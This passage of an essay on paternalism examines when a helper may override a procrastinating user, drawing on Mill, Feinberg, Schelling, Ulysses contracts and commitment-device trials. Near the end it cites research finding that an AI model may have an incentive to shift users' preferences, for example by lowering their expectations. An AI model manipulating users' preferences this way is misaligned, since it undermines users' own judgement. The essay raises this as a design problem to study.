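Robert Sugden, who co-wrote the attack on purification, goes further. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004) and his later book *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whether or not their preferences are coherent. A person who gains an option and loses none has at least as much opportunity as before, so nobody has to work out which option they truly prefer.

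Sugden's standard still needs an account of the person who has these opportunities. He describes a responsible agent who treats all her past and future actions as her own, including those she regrets or doesn't want to perform. On this view, the runner who stays in bed at seven and complains at noon is one person who later regretted how they used an opportunity, and that regret doesn't show that someone else should have made the decision.

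The friend should therefore make the run available and leave the user free to refuse it. Offering to come back at eight would give the user another opportunity. Pulling away the blankets, locking the bedroom, or hiding a compulsive exerciser's running shoes would be equally objectionable, because each removes an option. The standard gives less guidance on whether to mention how cheerful the user was after last week's run, because doing so doesn't change the user's options.

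Protecting opportunities can leave a user much worse off. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's savings example, a naive user would have joined a simple plan, but when a better plan is added, he joins neither. By Sugden's standard the extra plan is an improvement, even though the user ends up with no savings. Sugden can reply that the user is still responsible for the delay, but that won't satisfy a helper who cares about what happens to the user.

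Mitrouchev and Buonomo object instead that Sugden has to assume a higher self, much like the inner agent he rejects, that gathers a person's inconsistent choices into one intelligible story. The objection is strong against the claim that people must be able to tell such a story, but weaker against the claim that they can accept responsibility for what they do. The runner can admit that staying in bed was their own choice without being able to make sense of it.

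The standard is hardest to apply to users who want fewer options. In a master's thesis on Sugden's view of self-control, Lever argues that the idea of a continuing, responsible agent fits badly with people acknowledging that they have self-control problems. Sugden can avoid this difficulty, Lever says, only by claiming that few people think they have such problems. Sugden's evidence is that people rarely take steps to restrain themselves, but Lever considers this inadequate. Lever would instead define a self-control problem as a failure to achieve one's stable medium- or long-term goals. By that definition, someone who has meant for a year to take up running but has hardly ever run has a problem, even if they have never asked anyone to get them out of bed to run.

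## Deciding whether acting against the user's present wish is permissible

Suppose the helper has established that the report still matters, that the Friday user hasn't changed their mind about it, and that writing it is worth 4 units to them by the long-run standard. This doesn't show that the helper may switch off the film. Someone can be right that a friend would be happier in another job without being entitled to send in his resignation.

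In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin finds it very implausible that a benefit settles the matter so long as nobody else's interests suffer, because this ignores how the helper brings the benefit about. Doing someone good at their request differs from forcing it on them. One explanation is that running one's own life is part of what makes it go well, so switching off the film deprives the user of something the 4 units leave out. A large enough benefit could still outweigh that loss. The other explanation, which philosophers in Kant's tradition favour, is that competent adults have a claim to decide for themselves, and that no benefit can outweigh this claim. On either view, a helper has to justify overruling an adult, whereas with a small child, the person who wants to stand back usually needs a reason.

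### Mill's principle and the unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty*, Mill (1859) makes the best-known case against interference. He allows society to use force or the pressure of public opinion against an adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good is a good reason to argue with him, persuade him or plead with him, but it "is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling him or making him suffer for refusing.

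Mill defends this on grounds of usefulness rather than as an abstract right. He thinks that people know their own circumstances far better than outsiders do, and that they develop by making their own choices. In *Paternalism* (1972), Dworkin objects that arguments from usefulness can support only a presumption against interference, since an outsider will sometimes know better. He finds a second argument in Mill, that free choice has value in itself, but thinks this also permits some paternalism, such as restricting a person's freedom now to preserve more of it later. Mill himself accepts such a restriction when he argues that people should not be allowed to sell themselves into slavery.

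In *On Liberty*, Mill's main example of permissible force is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". But if the bridge is only risky, the man alone can judge whether crossing is worth it, and others may only warn him. Mill makes exceptions for a child, someone delirious, and someone in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents him from reflecting properly.

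The Friday user resembles the man at the risky bridge, because there is plenty of time to warn them and losing the afternoon is likely but not certain. A user who can pause a gripping film and explain why they would rather keep watching is still able to reflect, so they are not too absorbed to decide for themselves. Mill would also object to a helper who left the film available but charged the user 10 dollars to watch it, because he thought a tax meant only to discourage drinking differed from a ban only in degree.

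Mill says that punishing idleness is tyranny unless the idle person lives on public money or is breaking a contract. If a client has paid for a report the user is putting off, the client may insist on getting it, but then the reason for intervening is no longer the user's own good.

### Voluntary choices, means and ends

Joel Feinberg turned the bridge case into a general position in *Harm to Self* (1986). Under soft paternalism, the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when it needs to intervene briefly to find out whether their conduct is voluntary. *A Restriction Maybe, but is it Paternalism?* (2007) quotes ignorance, coercion and derangement as his examples of what makes a choice less voluntary. Hard paternalism permits interference even when the person knows what they are doing and has chosen it freely. Feinberg opposed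 hard paternalism, and Coons and Weber note in *Paternalism* that he questioned whether the soft kind was paternalism at all. Stopping a man from falling into a river he thinks he is crossing doesn't overrule any decision he has made.

Dworkin's encyclopedia entry makes a different distinction, between correcting people's means and replacing their ends. A weak paternalist would make someone wear a seat belt if that person cares more about safety than convenience, because going without one works against their own goal. A strong paternalist would do so even if the person knowingly cares more about convenience. The two distinctions are easy to confuse, especially since some writers use "weak" for what Feinberg calls "soft".

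Suppose the user wants to keep the client and believes that a report sent on Monday will do. A helper who knows that it won't can correct the user's choice of means. But if the user says that a free afternoon matters more to them than the client, a helper who blocks the film is replacing the user's end. Almost anything can count as a means if the end is described vaguely enough, which Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, calls the level of abstraction problem. If the user's end is "a good life", then the film, the client and the report are all means to it, and the helper can overrule the user on all three while claiming to respect their ends. The distinction between means and ends protects the user only if the helper has to name ends that the user would recognise, such as keeping this client.

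Some helpers would say they are protecting the user's real values from a passing mood. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, thinks this is easier to justify than imposing the helper's own values, particularly if the user could come to accept the correction by thinking it over. He adds that the helper must give up at some point. If the user has had time to deliberate and still disagrees, the values the helper attributes to them may not be theirs.

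### Whether present bias makes a choice less than voluntary

Under soft paternalism, the helper may act against the user's present wish only if something is wrong with how the user is choosing. Whether present bias counts as such a problem is disputed.

Sunstein comes close to saying that present bias can justify acting against a person's present wish. He would presume that people are the best judges of their own good, but only to the extent that they are well informed and sufficiently free of biases, including present bias. One of his examples is Pamela Harston, who knows she is entitled to a tax credit but hasn't applied because she is busy and not quite sure how. For a long time, she has thought she will do it next month. It would be odd to say that she has decided to go without the money. Dworkin mentions a related argument, that people who know they discount the future might reasonably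 agree to a law that forces them to wear seat belts.

On the other side, the Friday user knows the facts and nobody is forcing them to watch. They would get up if the kitchen caught fire, so they haven't lost control of themselves. If a β of 0.75 made a choice involuntary, most people's decisions to rest would be involuntary, and a helper could overrule almost anyone who chose to rest. Later regret doesn't settle whether intervening is permissible either. Reason's *Light Bondage* (2006) gives the example of an ageing man in poor health who laments his self-indulgent youth. He may now give too little weight to his past pleasures, just as he may have given too little weight to his future illness when he was young.

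The second answer seems better for sophisticated users, but not for naive ones. In the four-Saturday example, the naive user never agrees to write the report in week 4 and miss the best film. Like the man on the bridge, they don't know what they are choosing, so the helper may stop them long enough to tell them. If they believe the forecast and still go to the cinema, their choice is voluntary. Feinberg asked for a choice to be more voluntary when the harm was graver or harder to undo, so a choice that leads to a late report doesn't have to be highly voluntary.

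Often the user won't believe the forecast. It would be fairer to show them some evidence, such as the last three Fridays on which they made the same plan, and then accept their answer than to treat their disbelief as further ignorance. If the helper did that every time, the user's disagreement would never count.

### Three defences of stepping in

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's libertarian paternalism allows public and private institutions to steer people towards choices meant to make them better off "as judged by themselves", provided that people remain free to choose otherwise. The typical tool is a nudge, which changes how options are presented without forbidding any of them or significantly changing the incentives. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension scheme and let them opt out.

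Thaler and Sunstein add that some influence is unavoidable, since a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. This is a good argument about a menu or a computer's opening screen, but it is much weaker for a friend down the hall, who can stay out of the room. The phrase "as judged by themselves" rules out the helper's own taste but leaves open whether to go by the user's judgement on Monday or on Friday.

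Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed a different test, asymmetric paternalism, in *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003). A measure passes if it greatly benefits people who make mistakes and does little or no harm to people who don't. For example, a cooling-off period for door-to-door sales lets buyers who gave in to pressure cancel, and hardly inconveniences those who wanted the goods. The test responds to the complaint that such measures burden people who never needed help. Mill made this complaint about limiting the number of beer houses, which inconvenienced every drinker because some drank too much. Camerer and colleagues would accept the inconvenience if it were small. When the helper can't tell the two kinds of user apart, how small it has to be depends on how the total benefit to one group compares with the total harm to the other. But users who knew exactly what they were doing may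 also object to being treated as if they didn't.

Sarah Conly defends compulsion outright in *Against Autonomy* (2012). She argues that if people reason as badly as the research suggests, many who are left free to ignore good advice will end up with lives they don't want. She would ban cigarettes. She intends to correct only people's means, because interference must, as Ben-Moshe quotes her, reflect "individuals' actual values, not the values we might like them to have", and she doesn't claim to know which ends are worth having. She also requires that the measure work, that its benefits exceed its costs, and that no available alternative be more efficient.

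Those who prefer nudges reply that someone who rejects one may have a good reason (Sunstein, *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*). This is persuasive about the film but much less so about cigarettes, because most of the smokers Conly wants to protect say they would like to stop. Her argument is strongest when the harm is severe, almost everyone affected shares the goal, and milder measures have already failed, but an unwritten report rarely causes severe harm.

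### The main objections

Even a helper who is right about the film may insult the user by acting on that judgment. Sunstein quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who worries about what happens to people's self-respect when others keep arranging their choices for them, perhaps correctly. Conly replies that nobody feels insulted by the assumption that the man in the street can't do quantum mechanics, because he can't. She thinks we should treat people according to their real abilities, including their limited ability to choose well. Her comparison works for forecasting, because if people routinely misjudge when they will finish things, it is no insult to tell one of them so. It works less well for deciding how much an afternoon's rest is worth, because it isn't obvious that anyone is an expert on that. It may also matter that a law binds the people who made it, while a friend who takes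 away the remote control exempts himself.

People whom others restrain may also get no practice in restraining themselves. Mill wrote that accepting restraint in matters that affect nobody else "dulls and blunts the whole nature". Feinberg says in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* that people compelled to behave morally can hardly develop their own judgement. Automatic enrolment in a pension, for example, relies on the same inertia that kept people from enrolling, so they end up with savings but become no better at deciding to save. However, a user who never finishes anything gets no practice in finishing. If Ainslie is right that people predict their future conduct from what they have just done, completing a few reports might strengthen the user's resolve, even with help. Neither Mill nor Feinberg offers measurements, and whether help weakens self-restraint probably depends on how much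 the helper leaves the user to do.

The charge of manipulation applies mainly to helpers who avoid open force. Dworkin describes an office where someone hung a painting of eyes above the coffee machine. Workers paid for their coffee more often, though most hadn't noticed the painting or hadn't connected it with paying. He suggests that an influence like this limits people's autonomy if, on learning of it, they would reject it and it would stop working. A helper can apply this test by announcing the nudge. Announcing it doesn't necessarily make it ineffective. In a study of end-of-life care that Dworkin cites, a default option worked just as well when patients knew why it was there.

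Lying fails the test more clearly. A helper who invents an earlier deadline may get the report written, but the user is then planning around a false date. Dworkin treats such lies as wrong unless something weightier justifies them, and avoiding a late report doesn't. But complaints of manipulation also need some scrutiny. In experiments that Dworkin cites, people on the political left approved of nudges illustrated with liberal causes and disliked the same nudges when the causes were conservative, and people on the right did the reverse. Similarly, a user may well call a reminder manipulative after calling it helpful a few days earlier.

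The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that planners can't know enough to improve on people's choices. To set the right tax on a temptation, a planner would have to know what people truly prefer, how strong each bias is and how the biases interact. The planner would also have to know how people already control themselves, and whether they would stop if someone else intervened. All of this varies from person to person. For example, a biscuit tax doesn't help someone who already keeps no biscuits at home, and it makes them pay more when they buy biscuits for a party.

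Sunstein replies that users lack knowledge too. They know how they feel, but to choose well they have to predict how they will feel, and an outsider may predict it better. A driver who turns down a $75 safety package that includes a rear camera may never have driven a car with one. This reply is convincing for unfamiliar products, but less so for the Friday user, who has seen plenty of films and written plenty of reports. The objection is strongest against a single rule for millions of people and weaker against a friend who has watched this user miss deadlines for ten years, although the friend still doesn't know how much the user enjoyed the films.

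Rizzo and Whitman also expect modest interventions to become stricter. Each measure becomes the starting point for the next, which then seems like a small step, and when a mild measure fails to reach everyone, that failure becomes an argument for a stricter one. Prospect's *The nannyish state* gives the libertarian critics' example of anti-smoking campaigns that led to special taxes and then to bans. One can answer that people can judge each step separately and stop, and that some later steps may be good. Sunstein himself writes that supporters of nudges might accept mandates and bans if the evidence were very strong. His position is reasonable, but it is also roughly what Rizzo and Whitman predicted. A helper who begins with reminders could guard against such escalation by agreeing with the user at the start on how far things may go.

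### What different helpers may do

A friend has no authority over the user and usually little power, so the friend can be blunt. They can argue, plead, mock the film or refuse to watch it too. Mill explicitly allows people to avoid someone whose conduct they dislike. If the user has had enough, they can ask the friend to leave. Taking the user's laptop home is different, because the user could no longer end the interference by ending the conversation.

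Ben-Moshe discusses a man who is paralysed from the neck down in a riding accident and a few days later asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the request comes from the trauma and wants to refuse it. Ben-Moshe thinks that a delay may be justified, because the man might return to his earlier values once he has had time to think. During the delay, the doctors should have to keep explaining themselves to others who can hold them to account, since doctors know more than their patients, who may be too ill to go elsewhere. If the man has talked it through over a long period and still wants to die, the doctors should accept that. The case supports a delay because the decision is fatal and the patient has just suffered a terrible shock, so it doesn't justify a therapist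 in telephoning a procrastinating patient's client.

Pope observes that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who wrote a standard textbook of medical ethics, defend hard paternalism in individual cases but not as a policy. This seems a sensible limit for other helpers too, since a policy applies to people nobody has examined.

An employer may insist that the user write the report during paid hours, because the user is contracted to work then. The contract doesn't justify blocking films on the user's own computer in the evening to help them sleep better. The user may have agreed to the block, but people will agree to a lot to avoid losing their wages, so their agreement is poor evidence that they want the help.

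The state has the most power, is hard for the user to leave, and knows the least about any one person. These are reasons to hold it to a stricter standard than a friend and to require it to be open about what it does. Sunstein asks officials who change a default rule to say so publicly. One point in the state's favour is that citizens can debate and repeal its laws, whereas there is no such process for the rules a domineering husband sets.

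A hired assistant, whether a person or a piece of software, gets its authority from the user's instructions. It may warn the user and interrupt them briefly if that is part of the job, but when the user tells it to stop, it has no authority of its own to continue. Whether an instruction given on Monday to ignore Friday's protests changes this depends on how much weight such requests deserve. Software that controls the screen can do far more than a friend at the door, so an easy way to switch it off matters more. Who pays for the assistant also matters. Mill was wary of advisers who make a living from what they recommend, and users should be equally wary of an assistant whose maker earns more the longer people use it. If the user's employer pays for the assistant, the user should regard it as working for the employer.

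### Conditions for acting against a present wish

A helper who has no prior request to rely on and is acting only for the user's good should meet all of the following conditions, which lean towards soft paternalism.

| Condition | Who would reject it |
|---|---|
| The user is mistaken about what will follow, or is in no state to reflect | Hard paternalists and Conly, who would also overrule some informed choices |
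| The helper serves a specific aim that the user already has | Strong paternalists, who would also correct people's ends |
| The helper has warned the user, unless there was no time | Conly, where experience shows that warnings don't work |
| The interference is brief and the user can end it | Conly, and anyone else who supports bans |
| The gain clearly exceeds the burden, including the burden on anyone who needed no help | Kantians, for whom no gain justifies overruling a competent adult |
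| The helper is open about what they are doing and why | Those who defend well-meant lies |
| The helper's role covers this kind of interference | Those who judge an act only by its results |

On Friday, these conditions allow the helper to pause the film for a minute, point out that the user planned to write on each of the last three Fridays, and ask whether they still want to watch. If the user says they know this and would rather see the film, the first condition is no longer met and the helper should resume the film. Some users will lose clients as a result, which Conly would count against the conditions. Her objection is hard to dismiss for a user who has already lost three clients and hated it each time.

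## Weighing requests made beforehand and approval given afterwards

On Monday the user asks the helper to block the film site on Friday. They say they will probably beg to have it back and ask the helper to ignore them. The helper promises to do so. On Friday afternoon the user says they release the helper from the promise and want to watch a film. Schelling asks whether someone in the helper's position is still obliged to keep the promise, or even allowed to.

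Normally the person who receives a promise can cancel it. Someone who has promised a friend a lift owes nothing once the friend decides to walk. People can usually withdraw their consent too, so the user's words on Friday seem to end both the helper's duty and permission. But on Monday the user wanted a promise that would still hold after they said those words. If no promise can do that, the user cannot get what they asked for.

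### The request and the release

Schelling thinks that in familiar cases people side with the earlier request. If a man asks a friend to stop him driving home when he has drunk too much, the friend feels obliged to the sober man who asked, and who will want an explanation the next day. The Friday user's earlier request has further weight because they predicted that they would ask for the film. When they do ask, the helper learns nothing the user hadn't already allowed for. Schelling adds that freedom includes the freedom to bind oneself. People can borrow money because lenders can hold them to their promises, and a user whose helper always gives in loses an option they valued.

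On the other side, the user on Friday has to live with the restraint and may have learned something from it. Schelling imagines a patient who agrees to surgery without an anaesthetic and finds out during the operation how much it hurts, which they couldn't have known when they signed. The earlier request isn't always made calmly, either. People make vows to show off or in a burst of enthusiasm, and Schelling suspects that young people like tattoos because tattoos are permanent. Posner (1997), in *Are We One Self or Multiple Selves?*, gives none of a person's selves priority. He contrasts this with the economists Thaler and Shefrin, who side with the self that plans ahead.

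A helper can hold the user to an earlier request if the user wants to be released for a reason they had already considered, but not if the reason is new. On Monday the user foresaw that they would want to watch the film, but not that their brother would be in hospital. Schelling describes a smoker who arranges to pay a forfeit if anyone sees him smoking, and later learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. It would be cruel to hold him to the arrangement. "This is worse than I expected" is harder to classify, because the user expected some discomfort and may have misjudged how much.

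### Why courts won't enforce a vow

Under American law as Schelling described it in 1982, a customer can't authorise a weight-loss resort to hold him when he asks to leave. He can agree to pay nothing unless the resort keeps him there, but he can't sue it afterwards for letting him go. A contract needs a second party, who can always release the first. Someone who promises himself that he'll quit smoking is both parties, so he can release himself whenever he wants a cigarette. Schelling calls such a promise a vow, a term he got from the legal scholar Charles Fried. Someone who wants discipline can enlist in the army, but the army can hold him only because it has its own interest in the contract.

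The refusal also has practical reasons. A lender will pursue a borrower who doesn't pay, but nobody loses anything when a man skips the twenty push-ups he vowed to do before breakfast. To enforce his vow, the state would have to reward people for informing on him, which Schelling counts against the idea. He worries most that people would make "voluntary" binding vows under pressure, since employers, judges and spouses could demand them. He mentions a Los Angeles judge who offered probation to a woman convicted of welfare fraud if she let herself be sterilised.

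Lawmakers more often guard against impulsive decisions by requiring a delay, which stops people whose impulse passes before the wait is over. Schelling ends up favouring cautious experiments with binding vows, and thinks the dangers are smallest when the government isn't the enforcer. A friend who looks after the remote control on Fridays does so without government enforcement, but can't count on legal protection if they go further. Schelling thinks a court might protect someone who held a person back from a burning building, but probably not someone who kidnapped a smoker to stop him smoking.

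### Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells the crew to ignore his pleas for release. In psychiatry, a "Ulysses contract", or self-binding directive, is a document in which a patient who is well asks doctors to treat them during a future episode of illness, even if they refuse at the time. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* adds that the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances they wrote it for. These contracts suit illnesses that come and go, such as bipolar disorder.

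The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, explain that a patient aged 16 or over writes the directive with the professional who treats them, and an independent doctor assesses whether the patient can make the decision. According to Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, the patient must describe the signs that should trigger treatment, the care they want, how long it may last and how long the document stays valid. The patient also names a contact person. Before anyone treats the patient by force, a second psychiatrist reviews the case and a judge must authorise the treatment. A patient who wants to change or cancel the directive must meet the same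 conditions as when they wrote it, so they can't do this while they lack the capacity to decide.

The safeguards can delay intervention for too long. Scholten and colleagues report that authorisation can take more than four weeks, but a crisis may develop within days. Few Dutch patients have a directive. For an interview study also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) could find only seven who did, and they also interviewed thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Most interviewees approved of the directives, as would be expected of the patients, who had chosen to write them. Some said that reminding patients of what they had written persuaded them to accept treatment without force.

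The interviews also showed how hard it is to agree on when to intervene. One patient's directive allowed for a bit of excitement, and the patient found it hard to tell when that became the start of mania. Another patient's sister rang to warn that things were going badly. The staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear the sister was right.

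The largest body of evidence on what patients think comes from a 2017 British survey of people who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports that 719 of the 932 respondents (77 percent) thought self-binding was a good idea, 13 percent were undecided and 10 percent were against it. Of the 565 who gave usable reasons, 463 were in favour, and 411 of these said that illness distorts their thinking. One respondent, who gives staff permission to detain them if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Among the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 26 said their thinking is still valid when they are unwell. One of them, who enjoys being manic and gets a lot done, expected a psychiatrist to press them to sign away those periods as well.

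These figures probably overstate support among patients in general. Fewer than 6 percent of the people on the charity's mailing list completed the survey, and the question began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Most respondents were presumably well when they answered, so their answers may not reflect what they would want when ill. Schelling found the same fault in his own writing about getting up in the morning, which he did only when awake. But many respondents knew from experience what they were asking for. Doctors had already detained 36 percent of the supporters who gave reasons, compared with 25 percent of the opponents. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier analysis of the same survey, also linked interest in self-binding to experience of compulsory treatment and to trust in mental health services.

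*Addressing Akrasia in Childhood, Adolescent and Young Adult Cancer Survivors* mentions temporary restraint at a patient's own earlier request, a kind of Ulysses contract, as a possible response to akrasia, or weakness of will, but questions whether it is legitimate. Denner (2026) gives a reason for doubt in *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* Some authors want people who receive pig organs to sign away their right to withdraw from monitoring. Denner replies that a Ulysses contract is typically justified by an expected period of impaired decision-making, which transplant patients do not expect. Scholten and colleagues likewise say that doctors may not override a refusal by someone who still has the capacity to decide.

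The Friday user has that capacity, since they can follow an argument about the deadline and still want the film. The psychiatric practice therefore gives the helper no authority to ignore them all afternoon. It does support a weaker arrangement, in which a competent adult agrees on Monday that a change of mind on Friday will take effect only after a short wait. The helper could pause the film for a minute or so to remind the user of their plan even without such a request, but might reasonably make them wait an hour if they had asked for it.

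### What Ahab's silence proves

Helpers also justify intervening by what they expect the user to say afterwards. One respondent in the bipolar survey often comes out of an episode extremely grateful not to have died by suicide. When the illness returns, the same suicidal thoughts return with it, and the respondent is again convinced that they are true desires.

Schelling's example comes from an early sound film of *Moby Dick*. A whale has taken off Captain Ahab's leg, and the ship's blacksmith comes to close the wound with a red-hot iron. Ahab knows what will happen if nobody cauterises it. He begs in clear language not to be burned, and three sailors hold him down while the blacksmith applies the iron. When the story resumes, he shows no regret about it and bears the men no grudge.

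Schelling would thank the sailors afterwards if he were in Ahab's place, so he first thought this was an easy case. Then he began to wonder whether his thanks would prove that they had done right. If someone hurt another person to save Schelling's life, Schelling's gratitude wouldn't prove that the act was right. Ahab is in much the same position after the burning, since he gets the benefit and the pain is over. Schelling's saying in advance that he would want the iron doesn't help either, because he can say so without fear when nobody is about to burn him.

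Schelling then supposes that the patient recovers, thanks the doctor and learns that his other leg needs the same treatment. He asks whether the patient would take back his thanks, in case the doctor concludes that he wants it done again. Schelling sides with the Ahab who wants to live, but admits that he keeps his resolve only by not trying to weigh the pain against the life it saves.

Losing a film is trivial beside this, but the second leg suggests a way to test the user's approval. On Saturday, with the report finished and the film already missed, it is easy for the user to say thank you. The helper learns more by asking the following Friday, when another film is about to start, whether the user wants the block again.

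### When the help produces the approval

In his 1972 paper on paternalism, Dworkin gives later consent a larger role. He describes a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will come to see that they were wise. This makes sense for children, because their judgement develops in ways that parents can partly foresee. It is less convincing for an adult whose judgement will be no better the next day. A helper who intervenes on this basis can only predict that the user will approve, and if the user never does, they can't have the afternoon back.

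Even if a helper correctly predicts that the user will later approve of an intervention, that may prove little, because the intervention can cause the approval. Suppose a helper blocks films every Friday for a year. The user loses interest in cinema, makes friends at work and says the block was the best thing that ever happened to them. If a friend had taken them to the cinema every Friday instead, they might now be just as grateful for that, in which case their approval can't show which intervention was better.

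This objection doesn't discredit every change in what people want. Someone who asks a friend to make them practise the piano may hope to start enjoying it. If they later enjoy practising and approve of the friend's help, their approval fits a wish they had before the friend did anything. An earlier request is therefore useful for checking later approval, because it was made before the help could influence what the person wanted.

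Designers of software assistants face the same problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) showed that a system built as if people's preferences never changed can have an incentive to change them. For instance, an assistant that aims to have a satisfied user at the end of the month could succeed by getting the reports written or by persuading the user to expect less of themselves. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and found that every rule either risked unwanted influence or made the system too cautious.

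Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would judge an assistant partly by how it changes people's preferences over time. They cite evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences were weak or uncertain, and that the wording of a question can change the answer. A user who has spent Friday writing may come to like the result for similar reasons, although here the assistant made the choice. Kanwal and Tran want people to endorse the changes on reflection, but this can't be enough because an assistant might also shape what people endorse. They also want the changes to rest on sound beliefs and to have limits that guard against manipulation. Someone other than the assistant would have to check that these conditions are met.

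Help can also change people by making them depend on it. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) discusses trials of brain implants in which participants agree at the start that surgeons will remove the device at the end. Patient R, whose implant predicted her seizures, had to give it up against her will and described losing "a part of me". Zhao and Lin argue that a participant's original consent can be valid without settling whether surgeons may remove the device, because nobody knows beforehand what living with it will be like. They recommend asking participants again at intervals. Someone who has used a film blocker for a year may also find it hard to start work without it, even though it isn't part of their body. They may then want to keep the block because they have lost the habit of managing alone.

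### Terms for an agreement

A user who wants to be held to Friday's plan should agree on the terms with the helper in advance.

| Term | An agreement for Fridays |
|---|---|
| Scope | The helper may block film sites on the user's laptop from one o'clock to five, and may do nothing else |
| Trigger | The block starts if the user has written fewer than 300 words by one o'clock |
| Cooling-off period | The agreement begins only if the user confirms it a week after proposing it, and a request for release takes effect after an hour |
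| Exit | The block ends at once if the user is ill, has an emergency or no longer needs to write the report, and otherwise when the hour is up |
| Review | The agreement lapses after four Fridays unless the user renews it |

The trigger is a word count because both of them can check it, whereas they could disagree about whether the user is "procrastinating". The week before the agreement begins gives the user time to reconsider a promise made in a moment of enthusiasm. If an employer or partner wants the agreement, the user should also be able to refuse it without losing anything else.

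The hour's wait can help to separate present bias from a change of mind. The present-biased user in the earlier example preferred writing to the film until it was time to start. With the wait, a user who asks for the film at one o'clock can't have it until two. If an hour is long enough for both the film and the effort of writing to feel like the future, a present-biased user will prefer to write at two and won't ask. At two they will want the film again, but by then they can't have it before three. A user who has really stopped caring about the report will ask at one and get the film at two. Nobody can know in advance how long the wait must be for a particular user, so the user and whoever is helping them may have to adjust it.

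Schelling imagines a stricter exit rule for people who have themselves locked up to quit smoking. When they scream to get out, an inspector finds out why, and if they only want cigarettes, they stay locked up. That would be too strict for a competent user who wants to watch a film. Once the hour is up, the helper should lift the block without demanding a better reason.

Before the first Friday, the user should write down what would count as failure, such as finishing no more reports than before or dreading Fridays. Otherwise they may judge the block by standards they picked up while using it. At the review, they can use what they have learned to improve the terms, as one of the Dutch patients did after each episode of illness. They should spend two Fridays without the block before deciding whether to renew the agreement.

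## Offering a commitment device or a deadline

With a voluntary device, the user chooses the restraint, so the helper doesn't have to overrule anyone, at least until the user asks to be let off. The helper also doesn't need to measure β or take sides between the user's earlier and later selves. They can offer the device to everyone and expect those who need it to accept and the rest to decline, but this works only if the people who need restraint know that they need it.

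### Who accepts the offer

Suppose that in the week before the first of the four Saturdays, the helper offers to bind a sophisticated user to writing the report in week 1. With β at one half, the user counts every film at half its value at that point. They know that without the device they would write in week 2, which feels like a loss of 2.5 units, compared with 1.5 for writing in week 1. The device is therefore worth 1 unit to them. They would give up as much as 1 unit of enjoyment immediately to get it, or 2 units later, since they count later units at half.

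The naive user expects to write in week 1 anyway, so they see no value in the device and turn it down if it costs a penny or takes ten minutes to set up. They then write in week 4 and miss a film worth 13 instead of one worth 3. They won't pay anything to avoid this loss of 10 units, even though the user who stands to lose only 2 will pay for the device.

Slight overconfidence is enough to eliminate demand for the device. A user whose β is 0.5 but who expects it to be 0.6 or higher in future also predicts that they will write in week 1, so they see no use for it.

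The offer also has to come before the first Saturday, because by then even the sophisticated user would rather go to the cinema and write the following week.

### Trials in which people bound themselves

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports a trial with a rural bank in the Philippines. The bank offered 710 clients an account that paid ordinary interest but allowed no withdrawals until they reached a date or sum they had chosen, and 202 (28 percent) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about 8 dollars) more in the group assigned to receive the offer than in a control group, a difference equal to 81 percent of what clients had held at the start.

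Clients varied widely around the average, and about half of the new accounts never received a second deposit. The bank had also visited a third group to encourage saving without offering the new account, and Ashraf and colleagues couldn't show that the offer raised average savings by more than such a visit did. The offer did raise the share of clients whose savings grew at all by 5.6 percentage points compared with the visit alone. The researchers counted only money held at that bank, so some of the gain may have come from savings that clients had kept elsewhere.

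Few clients seem to have suffered. When 110 of the accounts with a target date matured, all but one of the owners left the money where it was. Clients who chose a target sum took a bigger risk, because if they stopped saving they couldn't withdraw what they had already deposited. After a year, only 6 of 62 had reached their target. But a client who never got beyond the opening deposit had locked up just 2 dollars, and the bank made exceptions for medical emergencies, a death in the family and moving away.

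Karlan also helped design a harsher device for smokers and test it with the same bank. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a contract under which smokers paid their own money into an account for six months and then took a urine test. If they passed, they got their money back. If they failed, the bank gave it to charity. Of 781 smokers offered the contract in the street, 83 (11 percent) signed. The average signer eventually staked about 11 dollars, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months.

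A year after the offer, the bank gave everyone it could find a surprise test. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those in the control group, where 9 to 15 percent passed. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people who did not take the test.

The effect is surprisingly large for a contract that nine in ten smokers refused. In the largest wave of the trial, 24 percent of the signers who took the test passed it, compared with 18 percent of those who had refused the contract and 14 percent of the control group. Since refusers far outnumbered signers, most of the gain came from people with no money at stake. Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about the contract may have made quitting seem more feasible. Chance may also have played a part. Either way, the trial is weaker evidence for the deposit itself than the headline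 figure implies.

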